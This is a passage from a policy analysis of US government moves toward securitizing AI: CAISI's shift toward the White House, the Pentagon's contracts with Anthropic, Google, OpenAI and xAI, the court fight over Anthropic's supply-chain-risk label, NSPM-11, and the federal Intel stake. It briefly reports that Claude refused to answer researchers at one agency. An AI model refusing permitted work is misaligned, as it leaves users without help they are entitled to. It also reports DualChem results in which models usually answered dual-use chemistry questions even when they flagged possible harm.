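The centre moved closer to the president. The Information, as cited by Reuters, reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to the report, Lutnick had himself invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it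 informally. Critics feared that findings the industry disliked would be softened or suppressed, while others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, because a director with the president's attention can raise an alarm faster than one inside NIST but can also more easily be told to keep quiet.

CAISI still publishes some work. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre under an agreement from February 2025, before the first renaming. The questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, have both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible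 harmful use for a question. Scale published the overall results but kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them.

On 24 November the centre also asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI system. Asking for public comments is ordinary procedure for a standards agency. Outsiders can learn from the draft how the government thinks a model should be tested, but not how any particular model performed.

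The administration has turned to a separate voluntary accord, which Trump and technology executives signed in September, to address the companies' own conduct. On 3 December officials and the signatories agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December 2026, and aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

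## What do the Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies show?

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These were fairly ordinary purchases of commercial technology, and on their own they are weak evidence of securitization.

Stronger evidence came in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to national security after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. President Trump has also written new terms for companies that supply AI to the military and intelligence agencies.

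### The awards of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards. It announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", which could serve combat, intelligence or office administration (CDAO, 2025). The office called this a "commercial-first approach" and said it had used its own purchasing authority to move quickly.

*Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes the awards as two-year contracts for prototypes. OpenAI's came first, and a Pentagon notice of 16 June 2025 listed it as an "other transaction agreement", a flexible type of contract that Congress allows for prototypes and exempts from most of the usual purchasing rules. The Pentagon uses such agreements for many kinds of technology, so using one for AI does not by itself suggest a departure from ordinary procedure.

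The Pentagon may spend up to $200 million under each contract, but it commits money only as it orders work. It initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, about 1% of the maximum. Some coverage presented the maximum as the amount awarded. CDO Magazine's *DOD CDAO Partners with AI Firms to Tackle National Security Risks* (2025) reported that the department was "providing the companies with $200 million each", whereas xAI had announced a contract worth "up to" that sum, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

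Even the full $200 million would have been small for most of the companies. Spread over two years, $100 million a year would have added about 1% to OpenAI's annual revenue, then about $10 billion, and 2.5% to Anthropic's, then roughly $4 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024. The money might have been significant only for xAI, whose sales were reportedly still in the hundreds of millions. The four contract ceilings together were less than 0.1% of the Pentagon's budget for one year.

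So neither side depended on the other financially, but the Pentagon does depend on the companies' technology. Nguyen and Horowitz describe the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology that it did not design, cannot replicate and cannot easily give up.

The awards also took no power from a civilian body, because none had overseen the military's own use of AI. But safety seems to have mattered little in choosing suppliers. The Pentagon's announcement mentioned no safety test that companies had to pass, and SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) called xAI's selection surprising because its chatbot, Grok, had recently promoted Nazi ideology.

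### How the companies came to work with the military

Three of the four companies had loosened their own rules before winning their contracts. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons or hurt people. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google had pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It withdrew the pledge in February 2025, five months before it won its contract.

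Anthropic wrote a separate usage policy for the Pentagon. By January 2026, this policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

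Those two limits didn't worry officials at first. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared the company to support Top Secret projects. So the companies had moved towards military work by choice and for commercial reasons, before the government threatened them.

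The Pentagon spread commercial models through the department. In 2025 CDAO was already offering them to military commands through an Army system and had built them into existing data platforms such as the Maven Smart System. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its whole workforce access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

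### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could join the GenAI.mil platform only if the company accepted "all lawful uses" and removed its own restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding.

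For three months Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to Lin's order, Amodei defended the limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

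On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Then he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its limits on use. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

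Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump wrote that Anthropic was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

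The president named a threat to the nation and demanded an exceptional response, which fits the 1998 theory of securitization more closely than anything officials said when they announced the contracts. But the supposed threat was an American company, not AI, which the Pentagon wanted to use more freely.

Civilian agencies complied within days. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Federal Housing Finance Agency all moved to drop Claude, although none of them had asked to use it for weapons.

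### What the label means in law

"Supply chain risk" is a term from US purchasing law. Officials normally apply it to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth issued two formal designations against Anthropic on 3 March 2026, each under a different statute.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
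|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure against attacks on Pentagon systems through global suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld, two to one (25 September 2026) |

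Under the first statute, the Pentagon can exclude a company from supplying its national security systems, either directly or as a subcontractor. For example, it could stop a missile maker from building Claude into a weapon's software, but not from using Claude to write job advertisements. The statute also gives the Pentagon no power over what the Treasury buys. Hegseth's announcement and Trump's order went well beyond these limits.

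The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He argued that AI models were easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days after the date on the memorandum, and one day after Hegseth's designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

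### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin provisionally ruled for the company on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The war with Iran was under way, and the judges saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

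In her final ruling in August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic had a hidden way into Claude after delivery, and claimed only that officials could no longer trust the company. The undisputed evidence was that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot change a deployed model or shut it down. To alter Claude, it has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" and noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

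Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit majority required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. If a model refused to cooperate during a battle, people might die. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this statute also required malicious intent.

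The California record contains a milder account of what appear to be the same two incidents. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about an operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. On this account, the incidents are weak evidence that a supplier is dangerous, though a judge who defers to the military on security would require less evidence.

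The two rulings are mostly compatible. The D.C. majority distinguished Lin's reasoning rather than rejecting it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). But they conflict on motive, since Lin found that officials were retaliating against criticism, while the majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The Pentagon also skipped steps that Congress required before the designation, but the majority treated this as a harmless error and let the designation stand. The skipped steps and the court's decision to excuse them count as evidence of securitization on the test of ordinary rules.

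On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

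At the start of December 2026, Lin's permanent injunction blocked the wider ban, but the second designation remained in force. It allows the Pentagon to tell contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, though they do not have to until a contracting officer instructs them in writing. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities" or for anything the company refused to do, but left open whether it did for other work.

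The government's conduct weakens the case for the label. The military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. Officials would be unlikely to welcome a hacking tool from a company they expected to commit sabotage.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's main argument is about the chain of command. Voters choose a president, who appoints the people who run the military, and these officials answer for what it does. A supplier that can forbid lawful uses shares command without answering to anyone. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the case more carefully in *AFPI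 Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over how the military lawfully uses them, because commanders then cannot be sure what will work.

The best factual support for this is Michael's testimony that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Having to make that call during an attack would be a problem for a commander.

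Amodei replied that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The court record partly supports him, because it shows that Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically or see whether the Pentagon kept to them. Its "veto" was a contract term and could not stop a mission. Amodei presented the limits as based on Anthropic's knowledge of what Claude can safely do. But the company also told the Pentagon that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values", an objection that would remain even if Claude became perfectly reliable.

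The chain-of-command argument works well against a supplier that could interfere once troops depend on its system, but is weaker against one that states its terms before signing, since the Pentagon can then buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. The phrase "all lawful uses" is also a problem because, in secret programmes, the government's own lawyers largely decide what is lawful. Congress could settle much of the surveillance question by updating the law, which would be more democratic than leaving it to Amodei or Hegseth.

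OpenAI's contracts make the Pentagon's position harder to understand. OpenAI said in principles published in July 2026 that its Pentagon agreements bar mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but treated Anthropic's limits on the same two subjects as a security risk. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's wording may leave more of the final judgement to officials, since it wrote that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. Lin offers another explanation, that officials objected less to the limits than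 to a company arguing for them in public.

### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

Trump made the lesson of the dispute general policy in his national security memorandum of 5 June 2026. He told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. A supplier also cannot materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

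Some of this is sensible for any military equipment, since nobody wants a supplier to switch off a model during a rescue or replace it overnight with a version that behaves differently. But the rule also creates a safety risk, because a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model cannot withdraw or repair the model without persuading the agency that uses it.

The White House memorandum also requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, including work done as a subcontractor. They can terminate "for default", which treats the company as having broken its contract, or "for convenience", which requires no fault and normally means paying for work already done. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year, for instance to test a system or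 share intelligence about threats, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Trump did not require agencies to tell Congress or the public.

It is less clear whether a usage policy like Anthropic's breaks these terms. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products (Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026)), and Klare also links it to the Anthropic dispute. The timing supports them. But Trump wrote about a company's "capability" to prevent use, and Lin found that Anthropic has no technical means of doing so. An agency that wanted to keep a supplier with written limits could argue that those limits do not give the supplier that capability, an argument OpenAI may need as much as Anthropic does.

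Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Where suppliers no longer set their own limits, that directive becomes the main rule on how autonomous a weapon may be, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### Customer, privileged customer or controller

A government acts as an ordinary customer when it buys what a company sells and goes elsewhere if it dislikes the terms. The July 2025 awards mostly fit this description. Hegseth could still have acted as one in February 2026 by letting Anthropic's contract end and accepting Amodei's help with the handover.

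In some respects, though, the government was already a privileged customer. It had its own version of Claude, looser usage rules than the public, and briefings on Mythos before Anthropic let anyone outside the company use it. The "any lawful use" clause extends this privilege, because other customers have to follow a supplier's usage policy. Armed forces often get special terms, so privilege alone is weak evidence of securitization. Most of NSPM-11 also falls under customer privilege, because a company that rejects its terms loses government work but can still sell to everyone else.

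The government controls a company when it can dictate the company's conduct even after the company turns down its business. Hegseth tried to do this by threatening to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, and later by ordering every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. He never carried out the threat, and Lin struck down the order. The Commerce Department's export controls on Mythos came closer to real control, but the Pentagon did not impose them.

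The surviving designation falls between privilege and control. Under it, the Pentagon stops buying Claude and can also forbid other companies to use Claude in their work for the military. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use this law, once associated with hostile or compromised suppliers, against American companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

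The pressure this creates depends on the supplier. Anthropic says that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than its contract could have paid. It could survive that loss because it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the contract's ceiling. A small company that sells mainly to defence contractors would probably have to give in.

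The dispute weakened outside scrutiny of military AI without taking anything from a civilian agency. Anthropic's limits were a company's rules that no voter had approved, but they were public and came from outside the chain of command. Without them, oversight falls mainly to the courts and Congress. On 20 November Trump made oversight by Congress harder with an executive order covering all federal contractors, not only AI companies. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must now tell the White House when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch, and must withhold any communications that officials consider privileged.

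## Is the federal stake in Intel a sign of securitization?

On 22 August 2025, less than six weeks after the Pentagon announced its AI contracts, Intel (2025) announced that the federal government would take a 9.9% stake in the company. The stake made the government the largest shareholder in one of the few American manufacturers of advanced chips.

The administration made the Intel deal partly for security reasons and often used the language of security to defend it. But the Commerce Department took the shares under an industrial subsidy law, and the shares gave officials no power over AI models. The stronger sign of securitization is that officials got the shares by holding back grants and pressing Intel for equity, which Congress had never told them to take. The administration also let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for part of the revenue, which is hard to explain if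 security was the main aim.

### How $8.9 billion became a tenth of Intel

The money came from the 2022 CHIPS Act, which provided about $52 billion to encourage chipmaking in the United States. The Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion for factories and about $3 billion more for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for military and other government use. Intel had received only about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration paused the rest, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

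In August the government agreed to release the unpaid money in exchange for shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August sets out the two parts of the exchange:

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid CHIPS Act grants | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave payments | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 (average) |

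Bloomberg Government's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) explains that the 9.9% is measured against Intel's "fully diluted" shares, which include shares it may still have to issue. If the government's 433.3 million shares are 9.9% of the total, the total is about 4.38 billion. At $20.47 each, all those shares would be worth about $90 billion, roughly ten times the $8.9 billion stake.

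The deal gave Intel no new federal money, because Biden's officials had already awarded the factory grants, but Intel got the rest of them sooner and on easier terms. Intel's description of the deal as an $8.9 billion investment is therefore incomplete, and so is Trump's boast that the United States had "paid nothing" for shares worth about $11 billion at the market price.

A third party holds the Secure Enclave shares in escrow and releases one for each $20 that the government pays under the programme. When Intel's eligibility for payments ends, Commerce receives half of any remaining shares for free and the other half are cancelled. If $1 billion were still unpaid then, 50 million shares would remain, and Commerce would get 25 million of them.

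### A shareholder that votes with the board

The government has no seat on Intel's board. Where the law allows, Commerce must vote for the board's nominees and the proposals the board recommends, and against any others. It can vote freely on proposals that would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. Fortune (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised non-voting shares and no meddling in the business. The shares do carry votes, but the terms mostly strengthen Intel's directors, as the company warned its other shareholders.

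Intel also gave Commerce a warrant, the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. Commerce can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. At Intel's share price on 1 December 2026, using the warrant would have gained the government about $10.2 billion at the expense of other shareholders. The warrant therefore gives Intel a strong reason to keep its factories, and it is the part of the deal most clearly designed to protect domestic supply.

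Other terms weakened that protection. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the day the deal closed, shows that Commerce no longer required Intel to share cash flow above set levels with the government, follow workforce rules beyond those in law, or meet project milestones to be paid. Commerce kept the CHIPS Act's limits on expanding production in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign entities.

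So Commerce kept the restrictions aimed at foreign rivals but gave up its main way of making sure Intel built American factories. The money came with "no meaningful strings attached", according to a critical letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). In the deal's defence, Intel was short of cash, and tying the money to milestones would not have produced factories if Intel could not afford to reach them.

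### From a security complaint to a share deal

The deal began with a complaint about Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the board that Tan's investments in Chinese chip companies could pose a "national security risk", according to Puck. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Tan resign.

Four days later Tan met Trump at the White House. He presented his experience in China as a strength and promised to put the proceeds of his remaining Chinese holdings into a blind trust, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*. Trump dropped his demand and praised Tan. Trump later told reporters that he had asked for 10% of Intel at the meeting and that Tan had come in "wanting to keep his job" (Michigan Public, *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*, 2025).

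According to Intel's internal notes, which became public through a shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief on 18 August against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He acknowledged that the board could refuse, but said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict, and he urged the directors to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump’s industrial agenda* reports that the board allegedly first heard of the demand on 20 August, two days before approving it. According to TechSpot, the board's minutes show that the directors found the terms unattractive. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants.

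Trump had named a threat, as in the 1998 theory of securitization, but the shares did nothing to reduce it, because federal ownership of Intel does not change what its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, owns in China. Tan's promise of a blind trust addressed that concern directly, without the government owning any shares. On this evidence, the security complaint served Trump more as leverage over Intel than as a reason to own part of it.

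### Did Commerce have the power to take shares?

The CHIPS Act neither authorises nor forbids the government to take equity. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* finds that the most likely legal basis is a clause that lets the Commerce Department make contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. To use this clause, the department would probably have to treat buying shares as a form of financial assistance, which Lawfare considers an expansive but plausible reading.

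In 2022, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment that would have required the Commerce Department to take equity or warrants from companies receiving grants, but the Senate did not adopt it. Opponents of the Intel deal can cite this as evidence that Congress wanted only grants and loans, which is partly how the Biden administration understood the law. But the Senate may have objected only to making equity compulsory. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which restricts agencies from acquiring companies, is a weaker obstacle because, according to Lawfare, it may mainly limit majority stakes.

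Lawfare concludes that the deal probably complies with the text of the CHIPS Act but violates its purpose, since Congress wanted to pay for factories and Commerce released Intel from commitments to build them. In NSM-25, Biden had told agencies to invest in strategic technologies, but only under their existing powers.

Lawfare contrasted the deal with President Truman's 1952 seizure of steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down. Truman acted against the owners' wishes, whereas Intel formally agreed. Lawfare expected few lawsuits because a company that has accepted a deal is unlikely to challenge it.

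Intel shareholder Richard Paisner challenged the deal in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), suing Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department on the company's behalf. He argues that the directors gave up a valuable stake for money Intel had already won, and that Commerce had no authority to demand the stake. He wants the court to undo the deal and award Intel damages, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. In his first argument, Paisner overlooks that Intel still had to meet milestones to receive the grant money it had won.

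Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that Commerce moved the case from a Delaware state court to federal court in April. In May, Intel and Commerce asked the federal court to dismiss it, and Commerce relied on the act's broad language about terms. The case was still open at the start of December. Intel had warned investors that the government might later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

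The legal evidence mostly counts against securitization. The Commerce Department, a civilian department, used a subsidy law, declared no emergency and has to defend its decision in court. It did not classify the terms, and Intel published them within days. The pressure on Intel departs more clearly from ordinary rules, since companies do not normally have to give up shares to receive a grant.

### Selling AI chips to China for a fee

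In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, each agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from AI chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, according to Shapiro's *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy*. Nvidia's deal covered the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*.

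Export controls are security laws that governments use to keep technology away from rival armed forces. The US government could charge Nvidia and AMD only because they needed its permission to export. Its power to charge them therefore came more directly from security law than its power to make the Intel deal.

Security concerns do not explain the fee on Nvidia's chip sales to China. If Nvidia sells $1 billion worth of H20 chips there, the US government collects $150 million and the Chinese buyers still receive every chip. The payment does not make the chips safer if they would dangerously strengthen China's military, and if they would not, the government has no security reason to restrict them. Charging more for the H200 makes sense as pricing, but because the chip is more powerful, the government has a stronger security reason to block its sale.

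One security argument for allowing some sales is that Chinese companies that can buy American chips have less reason to develop their own. This argument supports granting licences, but a fee that raises the price of American chips gives those companies more reason to develop alternatives.

The legality of these payments is also disputed. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a Los Angeles Times columnist has called the arrangement unconstitutional. Paisner has separately sued Nvidia's directors over the payments. Nvidia's lawyers reply that the company only confirmed it would follow federal regulations and made no illegal agreement.

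### Stakes in other chip companies

After Intel, the Commerce Department took stakes in smaller companies. In December 2025 it signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup developing an alternative to part of the chipmaking machines sold by the Dutch company ASML (Bloomberg Government, *US Commerce Invests $150M in Chip Startup*, 2025). By mid-2026, according to The Cable, the department also held stakes in the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and in quantum computing companies including PsiQuantum, Diraq and IBM's subsidiary Anderon.

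For comparison, officials used security law for two earlier deals outside the chip industry. The Pentagon appears to have relied on the Defense Production Act to buy a stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. The government used a national security review of U.S. Steel's sale to a Japanese buyer to get a "golden share" in the company, which gives it a say over certain company decisions.

| Deal | Did security supply the reason? | Did it supply the legal power? | Did officials use security language? |
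|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Partly, through domestic chip supply | No, a subsidy law | Yes |
| Nvidia and AMD payments | Not for the fee | Yes, export controls | The licences rest on it, but the fee is commercial |
| Later chip and quantum stakes | Partly, through supply chains | Not clearly | Yes |
| MP Materials and U.S. Steel | Partly, through supply of minerals and steel | Yes, the Defense Production Act | Yes |

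Nobody seems to know exactly how much the government owns. The Cable counted more than 20 equity deals worth over $50 billion, while the Council on Foreign Relations put the number at about 30. In July 2026 Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, citing Fortune, listed 32 positions across four agencies and found no central record of them. The current portfolio has no congressional authorisation or inspector general, unlike the programme through which the government bought shares in banks and carmakers during the 2008 financial crisis.

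### Domestic supply and political influence

Defenders of the Intel stake argue that the United States relies too heavily on chips from Taiwan, which China might attack or blockade. Former Intel directors, writing in Fortune (2025) two weeks before the deal, called such dependence "intolerable". Sanjay Patnaik of the Brookings Institution told The Cable that he doubted the United States would get the factories it wants without government support.

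This is a serious reason for public spending on chip factories, but it does not show that the government should own shares. The former directors instead suggested that officials might take money back from Intel because it seemed to have given up competing with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker. Biden had also pursued domestic supply, using grants. Industrial policy, in which a government supports chosen industries, explains the stake at least as well as securitization does.

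The second argument for the deal is that taxpayers who help rescue a company should share in its profits. Sanders and others on the left support this idea. The Intel stake has gained a lot of value, but such investments can lose money. The government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors from 2008 and lost about $10 billion of it. Biden's grants already entitled taxpayers to part of any unusually high cash flow from Intel's projects, but Commerce gave up that right in exchange for the shares.

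Critics worry more about political influence than about returns. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*, called the deal "straight-up coercion" and warned that companies would start making decisions to please the government. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told The Cable that the government could favour companies it partly owns over competitors with better products. So far, there is more evidence of pressure during the negotiations than of officials running Intel afterwards.

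Officials can also influence a chip company without using shareholder votes. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, days after saying it had no plans to. According to Kasanmascheff, the company said input from senior US officials had given the board confidence that his return posed no national security risk. Trump claimed to have persuaded the directors. As with Tan, a security concern about a chip executive gave the president a say in who should run the company.

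Another objection is that the case for the Intel stake has no obvious limit. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett called Intel a very special case because of the large sums it was due under the CHIPS Act. But in the same interview, reported in Reporter.gr's *Χάσετ*, he predicted more deals in this or other industries and linked them to Trump's wish for a sovereign wealth fund. If receiving public money and making something important to the country are enough to justify a stake, the government could demand shares from drug makers or farms as easily as from chipmakers. Invoking security makes such demands easier to defend without establishing where they should stop.

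### What the stake was worth by December 2026

Commerce could not sell any shares until late August 2026, and after that only through offerings to a wide range of investors. It appears to have kept them all, and it has not used the warrant. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) valued the stake at $27.1 billion on 1 December, when Intel's shares closed at $62.54. That is about three times the $8.9 billion in the agreement.

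The federal stake in Intel was worth about $61 billion in late June, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026). On 30 October its value fell by about $12 billion, to $28.5 billion, after Intel forecast weak sales (*Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion*, The Vanguard USA, 2026).

These valuations count all 433.3 million shares, including those still in escrow. Kasanmascheff reports that Intel released only about 24 million of the escrowed shares in the nine months to 26 September 2026. Those shares and the 274.6 million Intel issued in August 2025 were together worth about $18.7 billion on 1 December. The government may own somewhat more if Intel released other escrowed shares in late 2025.

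The government's percentage has also fallen. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives 5,044 million shares outstanding in July, so the government's 433.3 million shares, even counting those in escrow, were about 8.6% of the company. In October Intel (2026) reported completing a $23 billion public share offering, which probably reduced the percentage further.

### Chips are not models

Intel matters to AI because it makes processors for data centres, and its revenue from data centres and AI grew by 78% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But Intel is not a leading developer of frontier models. Owning Intel shares does not let Commerce see how OpenAI tests a model, demand changes to it or delay its release. The department's access to models comes from CAISI's agreements with developers.

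Export controls come closer than the Intel stake to government control over AI, because developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models. Officials can refuse export licences to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can buy. The Intel stake gives them no similar power over American developers.

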